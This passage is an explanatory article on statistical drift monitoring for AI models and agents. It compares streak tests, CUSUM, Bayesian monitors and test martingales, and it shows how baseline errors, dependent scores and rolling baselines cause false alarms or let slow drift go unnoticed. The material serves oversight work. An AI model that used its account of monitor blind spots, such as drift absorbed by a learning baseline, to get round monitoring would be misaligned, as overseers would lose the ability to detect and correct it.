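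Two control experiments help separate the possible causes of the failure. When Han and Qu fed independent synthetic scores directly into the monitor, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm under any condition, so the monitor's construction alone could not explain the failure. They then ran the full system, including the adapter, on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. All 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms each, although nothing in the data drifted.

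The alarms did damage because each one triggered an automatic response: the adapter changed more readily, reset its uncertainty estimate, and altered how quickly it discounted old data. The worst case came during a brief period of high errors in the weather data, when the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps, so the response never had time to fade. With the forecasting model TimesFM 2.5, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor, and the average error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that Han and Qu stopped all six clean runs at that step.

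Separate trials showed that resetting the uncertainty was enough to cause the breakdown. The breakdown also depended on the adapter receiving all 96 future values at once, which can't happen in real use. When the values arrived 96 steps later, none of the nine clean runs broke down, but errors were still higher than without the monitor. Even in simulations with real drift, which the response was meant to handle, the monitored adapter recovered more slowly than the unmonitored one in all three trials.

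### Why its scores were not exchangeable

A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li et al., 2026), identifies some of the causes. The system issued a new forecast at every step, and each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 true values, which is the overlapping-window problem again. Even with perfect forecasts and independent noise, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96.

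To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated perfect forecasts with and without the overlap and applied the textbook martingale. It passed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on random tie-breaking, when each forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared noise.

The alarms in the earlier drift-free simulation occurred instead because the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, and its scores rose as that estimate settled. Versions that learned the noise level raised alarms in all 60 runs, while those that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3. Longer warm-up periods eliminated the alarms. But on the real data, alarms still occurred in all 45 clean runs when the noise level was fixed. Removing the adapter didn't help either, since the frozen models' own errors crossed the threshold in all 45 runs with one scaling method and 39 with another.

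The follow-up also has an example of wrong tails. One version of the system used a single-observation cutoff instead of a martingale. The cutoff was meant to act on 0.1% of clean observations, but its median rate was 34%. This version still protected forecasts well against isolated corrupted values, because it only limited or skipped an update when it acted.

Han and Qu also tried detectors designed to control the mean time to false alarm, and these too fired on all 135 real runs. The experiments cover only one adapter design, five data sets and forecasts of one length. None involved a language model, and the martingale is neither a single-observation test nor a streak test. A monitor that scores separate replies may have no overlap. The results are still a good reason to distrust a guarantee until someone has checked the assumption behind it on the deployed scores.

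### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to space observations out. In the example where the flag rate immediately after a flag is 30%, the rate three observations after a flag is only 6.7%. A streak test that uses every third observation gives a false alarm after about 4,700 of them, or 14,200 observations in total. But it would take about 230 observations in total to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 76 when every observation is independent and used.

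On the real forecasting data, Han and colleagues gave the monitor only every 96th score, which reduced the number of clean runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. When they added a lasting change, a detector using this spacing raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 without the change. Its median delay was 405 or 501 steps, depending on when the true values arrived. Spacing removed the overlap but not the dependence already in the data, so the guarantee still didn't apply.

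Requiring a longer streak keeps all the observations, but if 30% of flags are followed by another flag, the streak must be six flags long to bring the mean time to false alarm back above 8,420. A streak of five gives only about 3,500.

The operator can also model the dependence by predicting each observation from the time of day, the conversation and the preceding scores. If those predictions are correct given everything earlier, flags become independent again and the original formula applies. But a more complicated model needs more healthy data and can be wrong in more ways. It may also adapt to the drift it should detect. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory where standard control charts would have stopped production far too often because successive temperatures were correlated. The paper does not model the correlation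 because the factory wanted to keep simple rules for when to stop.

The operator can test the complete monitor with a null run, which means running it on a period without drift and counting the alarms. The run has to preserve the original order and include everything that affects the scores, such as retries, rolling averages and automatic responses. The operator can then run the monitor on the same scores in shuffled order. If it raises few alarms on the shuffled scores but many on the original ones, the cause is either dependence between scores or drift that the operator hadn't noticed.

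Han and Qu recommend reporting such runs, with raw alarm counts, alongside any claimed guarantee. A general test for correlation cannot replace these runs. In one of the follow-up's simulations, the Ljung–Box test, which combines correlations over several time gaps, found dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2.

The main difficulty with null runs is that they need a lot of healthy data. To see about ten false alarms at a rate of 1 in 8,420, the operator needs 84,200 observations, and the standard error would still be about a third of the estimated rate. Collecting that many takes just over eight days at 10,000 replies a day, but it is impossible with weekly evaluations. Sixty shorter runs without an alarm would show only that the chance of a false alarm per run is probably below 5%. An operator with so little data can't verify a very low false-alarm rate for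 either test, and should make sure that an alarm only prompts someone to look.

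## When the baseline is uncertain or keeps learning

Both tests also assume that healthy behaviour is known and stays the same. In practice, the operator estimates it from a limited baseline, so the estimate is always a little wrong. Adding data collected after release makes the estimate more precise, but it can also cause the monitor to treat a fault as normal.

### A baseline mean that is slightly off

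Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimated baseline mean is 0.3 too low. If the model hasn't drifted, each score then has a 61.8% chance of falling above the estimated mean. By the waiting-time formula for streaks, eight in a row above it take about 120 observations on average, instead of 510. A one-sided alarm set three standard deviations above the estimated mean is only 2.7 above the true one, so its mean time to false alarm is 288 observations instead of 741.

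Errors of this size are common with a small baseline. The mean of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.3 when n is 11. With 100 scores the standard error is 0.1, and an error that large still cuts the wait for eight in a row to about 300 scores.

An error in the baseline changes the false alarm rate of the streak test more than that of the single-observation test, because it affects every step of the streak. When the baseline is right, a streak test that requires three scores in a row above 1.64 and a single-observation test with a limit of 3.68 both give a false alarm every 8,420 observations on average. If the baseline mean is 0.3 too low, the streak test gives one every 1,540 observations and the single-observation test every 2,710.

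An error in the other direction makes false alarms rarer, but the two errors don't cancel. If the baseline mean is 0.3 too high, the mean wait for a false alarm from the three-sigma test is 2,068 observations. If both errors are equally likely, the average wait is 1,178, longer than the intended 741, yet the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations rises from 12.6% to 17.0%. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) similarly warns that estimated limits on factory charts can make early false alarms more likely even when the average wait increases.

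Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a chart that adds up deviations over time and found that error in estimating the baseline still had a substantial effect with 1,000 baseline observations. Adjusting the threshold to correct the average wait before a false alarm moved it in the wrong direction, because a few very long waits dominate the average. They argue that an operator who uses one baseline for months should care about the false-alarm rate with that baseline, not the average rate over all the baselines that might have occurred.

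Their remedy sets the threshold so that the wait is long enough for, say, 90% of possible baselines. A computer draws many artificial baselines of the same size from the fitted baseline, as if it were the true one, and calculates how far off the threshold would be with each. The operator then raises the real threshold enough to cover 90% of those errors.

When only the mean is uncertain, the correction is to raise the limit by 1.28/√n, where n is the number of baseline scores. With 100 scores, the three-sigma limit becomes 3.13. If the baseline mean is exactly right, the higher limit increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 44 observations to 60.

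### One failure in twenty runs

The posterior predictive averages the prediction over the uncertainty in the baseline, which gives the right probability for one observation. An operator who multiplies these single-observation probabilities together will get the wrong probability for a streak.

Suppose an agent failed 1 of 20 baseline runs. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the belief is now Beta(2, 20), and the Beta-binomial formula gives the next run a 2/22 chance of failing, or 9.1%. Cubing this gives 0.00075 for three failures in a row. The correct probability is

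2/22 × 3/23 × 4/24 = 0.00198

which is 2.6 times as high. The second and third fractions are larger than the first because each failure is evidence that the true rate was higher than the operator thought.

The 9.1% is an average over many possible failure rates, and the higher rates account for most of the streaks. Three failures in a row are 64 times as likely at a true rate of 20% as at 5%. The runs would be independent if the operator knew the true rate, but without that knowledge they are only exchangeable. Earlier flags therefore change the operator's estimate of the chance of the next one, which violates the streak test's second premise.

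The mean time to false alarm is just as uncertain. Three failures in a row take 8,420 runs on average to occur if the true rate is 5%, but 155 if it is 20%. This baseline leaves a 5.8% chance that the true rate is above 20%. Requiring four failures in a row lowers the probability of a streak in the next four runs to 0.0004.

A longer baseline helps mainly because it contains more failures. After 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the correct probability of three failures in a row is only 6% higher than the cube of the estimated failure rate. After 1 failure in 1,000 runs, it is still almost three times as high, although both probabilities are tiny.

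### Calibrating an alarm by simulation

Simulation can account for this shared uncertainty if each simulated sequence uses a single failure rate throughout. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) calibrates a Bayesian control chart this way. The chart calculates the probability that a process is currently healthy and signals when that probability falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, Ross draws a failure rate from the posterior distribution given the baseline data, simulates 200 healthy observations at that rate, and repeats this many times. This threshold gives about one false signal per 200 observations on average.

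The chart itself scores a run of healthy observations by multiplying their separate predicted probabilities, which is the multiplication error. The calibration largely compensates for this, because the simulated sequences used to set the threshold contain as many streaks as the uncertainty implies.

Ross tested the chart on simulated times between failures. Failures came at a rate of 10 per unit of time in the healthy state and 40 after a fault. The baseline had 50 observations. The chart detected the fault after 6.5 observations on average, compared with 8.2 for an existing method that also estimates the healthy rate. The two methods had slightly different false-alarm targets, so the comparison is approximate.

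A short baseline harmed detection much more than a poor initial guess. When the initial belief centred on a rate of 15 instead of 10, the delay was 7.2 observations with 50 baseline observations and 17.2 with 5. With 5 baseline observations and a very vague initial belief, the calibration became unstable and the chart missed 19% of first faults, each of which lasted 50 observations.

Ross also contaminated the baseline with observations from the faulty state. The average delay rose only from 6.6 observations to 6.9 with 5% contamination and 7.2 with 10%, and the chart missed no faults. But the test was a mild one. The faulty observations were short intervals, and an interval can't be shorter than zero, so replacing a tenth of the baseline can lower its average by no more than about a tenth. A few extremely long intervals could distort the average far more. Ross doesn't claim that this test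 shows general robustness.

Ross set up the chart to expect faults that raise the failure rate to around 40. When the rate fell to 5 instead, the chart missed 77% of first episodes and 44% of second ones. Similarly, a monitor built to catch a model that refuses too often could miss one that has stopped refusing. Ross recommends a broader prior, or a mixture of priors, when changes in both directions matter.

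This calibration controls the average number of false signals across all the rates that are plausible given the baseline. If the true rate is one of the less favourable ones, the operator will still get more false signals than planned. Gandy and Kvaløy's 90% rule protects against most such cases but makes detection slower.

### A threshold from the wrong comparison

Some operators estimate normal variation by splitting the baseline in half and comparing the halves. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show in *Recursive Governance* that this can give a completely wrong threshold. Their monitor converts an AI agent's written reasoning into vectors of 128 numbers and measures the angle between the average baseline vector and the average vector from the latest 100 production runs. They tested it on 17 simulated agents with artificial vectors, so no language model was involved.

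For the agents with the greatest potential for harm, the baseline had 500 runs. The expected squared error of an average is proportional to 1/n, so the expected squared distance between two halves is proportional to

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

while the distance that the monitor measures in production is proportional to

1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The production distance is 50% larger even when nothing has changed. That is a large difference, because a distance summed over 128 dimensions varies by only about 13% around its mean. A threshold meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents should therefore flag about 94% of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj report a rate of roughly 90%.

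Small baselines cause the opposite error. The agents with the least potential for harm had 50 baseline runs, so each half had only 25 and the halves differed from each other more than production differed from the full baseline. The threshold came out at 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, and one agent that had drifted received only a mild flag.

The solution is to imitate the production comparison exactly. Narayanan and Nagaraj sample with replacement from the baseline data to create an artificial baseline the same size as the real one and, separately, an artificial window of 100 runs. They measure the distance between the two, repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold from the resulting distances. With this method, all ten unchanged agents stayed below their thresholds, and all seven drifted agents exceeded theirs by a factor of at least 3.3. The simulated drift was large, so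 these results are little evidence of how well the method detects subtle changes.

Even the corrected threshold gives these agents the intended 10% flag rate only on average over possible baselines. With 50 baseline runs, two thirds of the expected distance comes from error in the baseline, and that error is the same in every later comparison. By a normal approximation, the flag rate would be about 20% if the baseline were one standard deviation worse than average, and less than 1% if it were one standard deviation better.

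### When the monitor learns to expect failure

If the monitor in the example of 1 failure in 20 runs updates its estimate of the failure probability after each run, three consecutive failures have surprisals of 2.40, 2.04 and 1.79 nats. An alarm set at 2.5 nats never fires, and each failure scores further below the threshold. After 18 failures in a row, the estimated probability that the next run fails would be one half.

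The three surprisals add up to 6.23 nats, which is −ln 0.00198. Updating therefore gives the correct probability for the whole streak. The monitor misses the evidence only because it compares each failure with the threshold separately.

The streak test has the same problem. With a flag level of 2.3 nats, a monitor with a frozen baseline flags all three failures and completes a streak of three. The monitor that updates its baseline flags only the first, so its streak never exceeds one.

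A baseline that keeps learning absorbs slow drift even more easily. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.01 standard deviations with every observation, and the monitor predicts each score from the average of the previous 30. That average lags 15.5 observations behind, so new scores exceed the prediction by only about 0.16 standard deviations on average, however far the mean has moved. A one-sided three-sigma test then raises an alarm about once in 450 observations, compared with once in 741 when nothing is changing. With a fixed, accurate baseline, the same test has an even chance of raising an alarm within about 95 observations of the drift starting.

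In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated this for an agent choosing among six tools. From step 50 to step 300, the agent's use of low-risk tools fell steadily from 75% to 15%, although it never used a forbidden one. One score compared recent tool use with the agent's own history, using a rolling 30-step window, and the other compared it with a 50-step snapshot taken when the agent was first authorised.

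The rolling score reached 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end, although tool use was still moving away from the original mix. Fernandez attributes the fall to contamination of the reference by drifted behaviour. The score based on the fixed snapshot passed its threshold of 0.20 at step 256, more than 200 steps after the drift began, and ended at 0.217.

This is better evidence for the mechanism than for the fixed score as a detector. The rolling score ended higher in two of the three simulated scenarios, including this one. The two scores' values aren't directly comparable, because the fixed score also includes the riskiness of the tools and how far the agent delegates tasks. The fixed score ended higher in the third scenario, but the drift there was mainly in delegation, which the rolling score didn't measure. Fernandez reports one random seed for each scenario and no matched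 false-alarm rates. The rolling score could plausibly fall to near zero eventually, but Fernandez reports only the fixed score for the longer simulations of 1,000 steps.

### Why operators still update

A fixed baseline becomes outdated when the legitimate use of a model changes. If a coding assistant's users move from small scripts to large projects, its failure rate may rise even though the model is no worse. A monitor with the old baseline would keep raising alarms. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which describes a drift monitor for AI agents, gives this as the reason for revising the monitor's reference examples. Hospitals have the same problem, and *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) advises them to recalculate their control limits after any major change in patients' risk factors.

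The behaviour an operator accepts can also change. If an operator deliberately makes a model refuse less often, the old refusal rate is no longer the right baseline. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends refreshing the reference cases whenever prompts, tools or the underlying model change.

A small baseline is another reason to update it. An operator with 20 baseline runs would know the failure rate much better after another 500. If those runs were healthy, ignoring them would waste most of the available evidence. But it is hard to establish that they were healthy without relying on the monitor they are supposed to improve.

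### Updating without absorbing drift

One compromise is to discount old data gradually, which can make drift detectable if it is fast enough. For instance, the monitor could reduce the weight of all earlier observations by 1% each time a new one arrives. Its baseline then lags 100 observations behind on average. If the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per observation, the gap between the current mean and the baseline settles at one standard deviation, which is large enough to detect. If the drift is ten times slower, the gap is only 0.1 standard deviations and the monitor will probably miss it.

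Discounting also helps in a different way when a chart plots its own running estimate, because a long baseline makes that estimate slow to move. *A first look at the performances of a Bayesian chart* (2015) gives an example in which charts with baselines of 20 and 30 samples missed a change throughout the 15 samples that followed it. When only the last ten baseline samples carried over into the running estimate, the charts detected the change after 10 and 5 samples respectively. The example used a single data set, partly extended by resampling.

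Another option is to measure drift from both the previous version of an agent and a stable reference. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* recommends this, along with checking performance on older tests. Comparing with the previous version shows the effect of the latest update, and comparing with the stable reference shows the total change from many small updates. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more often with successive releases, so comparing each release only with the one before would have understated the overall rise.

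The fixed reference also needs a stable scorer. If a judge model changes, healthy behaviour can appear to drift. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting changes in the judge with a fixed set of examples that people have already graded.

The operator can also forbid automatic updates to the baseline and replace it only after a review. When a provider releases a new model version, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard its baseline and recent data, and repeat its validation before setting a new baseline and threshold. For the agents with the greatest potential for harm, the new baseline needs at least 500 runs, and people must check at least a tenth of them. This prevents a gradual fault from entering the baseline unnoticed, but the operator has to know about the new version, and providers don't always announce one.

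A review can still let behaviour worsen in small steps. If each new baseline may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five replacements can add up to a five-point fall without failing a review. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing each new baseline directly with the old one and limiting the total decline across all replacements. The comparison uses fresh test cases that were not used to develop the update. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

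*Nautilus Compass* has a lighter version of such a review. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and the software proposes new reference examples from their answers and tests these against the original set before adopting them. This depends on users recognising drift, but they may get used to gradual changes, just as a rolling baseline absorbs them.

Ross offers a compromise that lets the estimate of current behaviour move freely but fixes the range of acceptable behaviour. In one simulation, each batch had 500 items and a defect rate of up to 2% was acceptable. The true rate rose from 1% to 4% over 60 batches. With a threshold calibrated to about one false signal per 200 healthy batches, the monitor signalled almost as soon as the rate passed 2%, but it also signalled an average of 1.6 times while the rate was still acceptable. Signalling only when the rate was more likely than not to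 be above 2% reduced these early signals to 0.26 but increased the delay to 2.9 batches.

This approach suits scores with a meaningful limit, such as the highest failure rate that users can tolerate. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's tone or an agent's choice of tools, because the operator may not know what is unacceptable until someone complains.

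## Adding up surprise over time

Both tests discard evidence whenever an observation is below the limit. A monitor that keeps a running total of surprise can detect small, lasting changes much sooner, but errors in the baseline also add up in that total.

### The cumulative sum

Ewan Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the best-known method of this kind in 1954. It is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each observation gets a score sₜ, which is positive if the observation suggests drift and negative if it suggests that nothing has changed. The monitor adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

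Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ)

The test raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, a long healthy period would leave a large negative total, which drift would have to cancel out before it could raise an alarm.

The streak test is an extreme case of the CUSUM, in which one ordinary observation cancels all earlier evidence. Each flagged observation scores 1, every other observation scores −r, and h equals r. Before an alarm the total is at most r − 1, so an ordinary observation always returns it to zero, and only r flags in a row can bring it to h. When r is 1, this is the single-observation test.

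A better score uses the size of each deviation. If the operator can state a distribution f₁ for behaviour after a change, as well as the baseline prediction f₀, the natural score is the log-likelihood ratio:

sₜ = ln [f₁(yₜ) / f₀(yₜ)]

The CUSUM test scores each observation by its surprisal under the baseline minus its surprisal under the alternative. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, if both distributions are right and the observations are independent, no other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case detection delay.

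For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and an alternative in which the mean rises by one, the log-likelihood ratio is y − ½. Suppose six observations in a row are 1.2, 0.9, 1.8, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline mean. None is extreme, and the two that exceed the streak test's limit of 1.64 are not adjacent. But the CUSUM rises from 0 to 4.9 over the six observations, and the 0.4 observation lowers it by only 0.1.

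An approximation by David Siegmund gives the average wait for an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average score per observation and b is h + 1.166, where the 1.166 allows for the total overshooting the boundary. In a healthy model Δ is −½, and setting h to 7.18 gives 8,420 observations to a false alarm, the same as for the other two tests. After a rise of one standard deviation Δ is +½, and the formula gives a delay of 14.7 observations. The table compares the three tests. The CUSUM's delays for the larger shifts are calculated directly because the approximation is less accurate there.

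| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | One score above 3.68 | Three in a row above 1.64 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 8,420 | 8,420 | 8,420 |
| 0.5 | 1,336 | 569 | 70 |
| 1 | 268 | 76 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

### The price of an alternative

To use a CUSUM, the operator has to specify what kind of drift to look for. Misjudging the size of the shift usually does little harm. A CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation detects that shift in about 48 observations instead of 70, and a shift of one standard deviation in about 18 instead of 15. Watching for changes in both directions also adds little delay. It requires a second sum for decreases, and raising both heights to 7.87 keeps the overall false-alarm rate the same. The delay for a shift of one standard deviation then rises from 14.7 to 16.1 observations.

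Getting the kind of change wrong delays detection more. The earlier fault raises one score in ten by four standard deviations, so the average reply is only 0.4 standard deviations above the baseline mean, and the score y − ½ is still negative on average. The CUSUM needs several faulty replies close together to detect the fault, which takes roughly 40 replies, compared with 16 for the single-observation test.

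An operator who expected partial faults could use a different score, ln(0.9 + 0.1e^(4y − 8)). It subtracts at most 0.105 for an ordinary reply, but adds 5.7 for a reply four standard deviations above the mean. By Moustakides's result, this CUSUM needs at most 16 replies to detect the fault. However, few operators will know in advance that the next fault will affect a tenth of the traffic.

A CUSUM also depends more heavily on the baseline. If the estimated mean is 0.3 standard deviations too low, the mean time to false alarm falls from 8,420 observations to about 300, compared with 1,540 for the streak test and 2,710 for the single-observation test. A baseline error of 0.3 has the same effect as a drift of 0.3, so the CUSUM's sensitivity to drift also makes it sensitive to baseline errors.

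Dependence between observations has a similar effect. In the normal example, a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring observations, fading geometrically with distance, would cut the mean time to false alarm to a few hundred observations. *Phase II control charts for autocorrelated processes* (Triantafyllopoulos and Bersimis, 2016) cites research from the 1970s that found standard CUSUM charts unreliable even when the correlation is weak. It therefore models the correlation and monitors the prediction errors instead of the raw observations.

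### Failures need not be consecutive

Adding up scores works especially well for pass/fail results, which neither of the simpler tests handles well. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 2% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 6%. A failure scores ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10 nats, and a pass scores ln(0.94/0.98), or −0.042 nats, so about 26 passes cancel one failure.

With an alarm threshold of about 7.4 nats, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 127,550 replies on average, the same as the rule of three failures in a row. It detects the rise in about 255 replies, which takes a little over a day at 200 replies a day, while the three-failure rule takes 25 days.

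A CUSUM can also detect smaller changes. One that scores each reply, with a 3% failure rate as its alternative, can detect a rise to 3% in 12 days, while the daily alarm at 12 or more failures takes 54 days at the same false-alarm rate. If the failure rate jumps to 6% instead, the CUSUM takes about two days, hardly longer than the daily count.

### West and Harrison's monitor

An operator may have no particular alternative in mind. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, describe a monitor for this situation, which also tries to distinguish outliers from lasting changes. It compares the usual prediction p with a vaguer one, p_A, through a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the newest observation:

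Hₜ = p(yₜ) / p_A(yₜ)

A value below 1 favours the alternative, vaguer prediction. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016), which applies the method to counts of visitors moving around the Fox News website, calls this alternative "purely synthetic". The alternative has the same mean as the usual prediction but a larger variance, so it gives more probability to both high and low counts.

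One way to make the prediction vaguer is to raise the monitor's probability distribution for the failure rate to a power between 0 and 1 and rescale it to a total probability of 1. In the example with 20 failures in 1,000 baseline replies, a power of 0.1 changes the distribution from Beta(21, 981) to Beta(3, 99), the same distribution that 2 failures in 100 replies would give. The table shows the resulting Bayes factors for a day with 200 replies.

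| Failures in the day | Usual prediction | Vaguer prediction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 18% | 11% | 1.61 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.20% | 2.5% | 0.08 |

*Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* uses 0.1 as an example threshold. At that threshold, a single day with 12 failures is enough to raise an alarm.

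The monitor also multiplies the Bayes factors of recent consecutive observations. For every possible starting point it takes the product up to the present, and the smallest of these products is the cumulative Bayes factor Lₜ. The best starting point is either today or the one that gave the smallest product yesterday, so

Lₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Lₜ₋₁)

Five days with 8 failures each give 0.61⁵, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold even though no single day was close to it.

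Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln Lₜ = −ln Hₜ + max(0, −ln Lₜ₋₁)

This is Page's recursion with −ln Hₜ as the score, except that it applies the floor at zero just before adding each score instead of just after. This difference doesn't affect the alarms. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a height of 2.3 nats.

The recursion also shows that Lₜ can never be larger than Hₜ, so any observation extreme enough to raise an alarm by itself triggers the cumulative test too. Calculating Hₜ separately adds no alarms, but it helps with diagnosis. A very low Hₜ after a series of ordinary observations suggests an outlier or a sudden change, while a low Lₜ built up over several days suggests a smaller, persistent change.

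The third part of the monitor is a limit on the run length, the number of observations in the current product. It compensates for a weakness of the vague alternative, which doesn't predict that successive deviations will be in the same direction. A day with 7 failures has a Bayes factor of 0.87, so the product would take 17 such days to fall below 0.1. With a run-length limit of four, the monitor would raise an alarm on the fourth day. The limit is a kind of streak test, except that an ordinary day ends the run only if it brings the product back to 1 or more.

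West and Harrison use alarms to reject outliers automatically and to adapt the forecasting model after abrupt changes. This is useful when the aim is to keep forecasting well, but riskier for an operator who wants to know about faults, because the model may adapt to them. Automatic responses to false alarms also caused much of the damage in Han and Qu's forecasting experiments.

The vague alternative still requires a choice of power. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* that this choice can determine whether an observation counts as an outlier. In the failure example, a single day triggers an alarm at 12 failures with a power of 0.1 and at 20 with a power of 0.5. As the power approaches zero, every failure rate becomes equally plausible and the cut-off is 14. A day with 8 failures then favours the baseline by a factor of 8,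 although it counts against the baseline with a power of 0.1.

Billio and colleagues propose using the smallest Bayes factor over a range of powers, averaging over those powers, or choosing the power from a target false-alarm rate and a target chance of detection. The last option seems best for a monitor because the operator can interpret those targets.

Other research connects these Bayesian monitors to older sequential tests. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed adding up log-likelihood ratios, rejecting the baseline if the total reaches an upper boundary and accepting it if the total reaches a lower one first. Harrison and Veerapen (1994), in *A bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*, note that a one-sided CUSUM is in many cases equivalent to a sequence of these tests, each starting when the previous one accepts the baseline. Harrison and Lai (1999) start from the losses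 caused by wrong decisions instead, and their most practical scheme is also a CUSUM in many common cases.

Triantafyllopoulos and Bersimis use a coarser rule. They invert the Bayes factor, so that large values are evidence of a change, and raise an alarm after one value above 10 or two values between 3.2 and 10 within four observations. Since 3.2² is about 10, two moderate values together provide roughly as much evidence as one strong value. But the rule doesn't count evidence against a change. Values of 3.5, 0.1 and 3.5 would raise an alarm, although their product is only 1.2.

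### Betting against "no change"

All the rules so far will raise a false alarm if the monitor runs long enough. An ordinary significance test repeated every day has the same problem. At a 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm after t independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which passes 50% on day 14 and is almost 100% after a year.

GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation for a software library that helps validate AI systems, explains how to avoid this by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each observation, the gambler chooses what each possible outcome will pay, but the average payout under the baseline cannot exceed the stake.

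The likelihood ratio satisfies this condition. If the baseline failure rate is 2% and the gambler bets on 6%, a failure multiplies the money by 3 and a pass multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959), so the gambler can make money only by luck. If the failure rate has risen to 6%, the money tends to grow.

Suppose many such gamblers each plan to stop on reaching 20 units. Because no bet is favourable, the average amount they hold, counting those who have stopped, never exceeds 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their money alone would bring the average above 1. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939.

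An operator can therefore check the total after every observation and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. When the bets are exactly fair, statisticians call the gambler's running total a test martingale. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence whose average under "no change" is at most 1 at any stopping time, even if the decision to stop depends on the data seen so far.

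*Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel) applies this to the probability integral transform, u. Because u is uniform for calibrated continuous predictions, any non-negative curve with an area of 1 under it between 0 and 1 is a fair bet. For example, a gambler who suspects that predictions are too low would choose the curve ½ + u, which pays up to 1.5 when observations are higher than predicted and as little as 0.5 when they are lower.

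Their example is a weather forecaster who plans to check calibration after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid, because the data influenced when to test. Waiting can also fail. If the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the values for the whole year may look uniform. A test martingale lets the forecaster act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

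When forecasts look more than one step ahead, successive values may be dependent even if each forecast is calibrated. Arnold and colleagues define calibration to allow for this, because a forecaster can't use outcomes that haven't arrived yet.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is different from a mean time to false alarm. A CUSUM with a mean time of 8,420 observations is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and has about a 63% chance of doing so within the first 8,420. With a 5% bound, at least 95% of monitors of models that haven't drifted never raise one.

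Betting also explains the mean time to an alarm. Suppose a new gambler arrives before each observation with one unit, bets it on that observation being flagged, and keeps betting everything on the next flag until they lose. Each observation has a 5% chance of being flagged, so a fair bet pays 20 times the stake. The streak test raises an alarm after three flags in a row. At that point, the gamblers who arrived for the last three observations have 8,000, 400 and 20 units, and everyone before them has lost their money, so the total is 8,420. Because the bets are fair, the average total equals the average amount the gamblers brought in. They brought one unit per observation, so the alarm comes after 8,420 observations on average.

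In a CUSUM, every gambler bets on the same alternative, and the monitor tracks only the richest one. That gambler has at least e^h units when the alarm sounds, so the mean time to false alarm is at least e^h observations. This lower bound holds without Siegmund's approximation, provided the scores are log-likelihood ratios and the baseline prediction remains correct.

To bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the monitor has to limit the total new money to one unit. Suppose the first gambler gets all of it and bets on a rate of 6% when the true rate is 2%. The gambler loses an average of 0.019 nats per reply and has almost nothing left after 10,000 healthy replies. If the rate then rises to 6%, the gambler needs about 7,200 replies, or 36 days, to reach 20 units.

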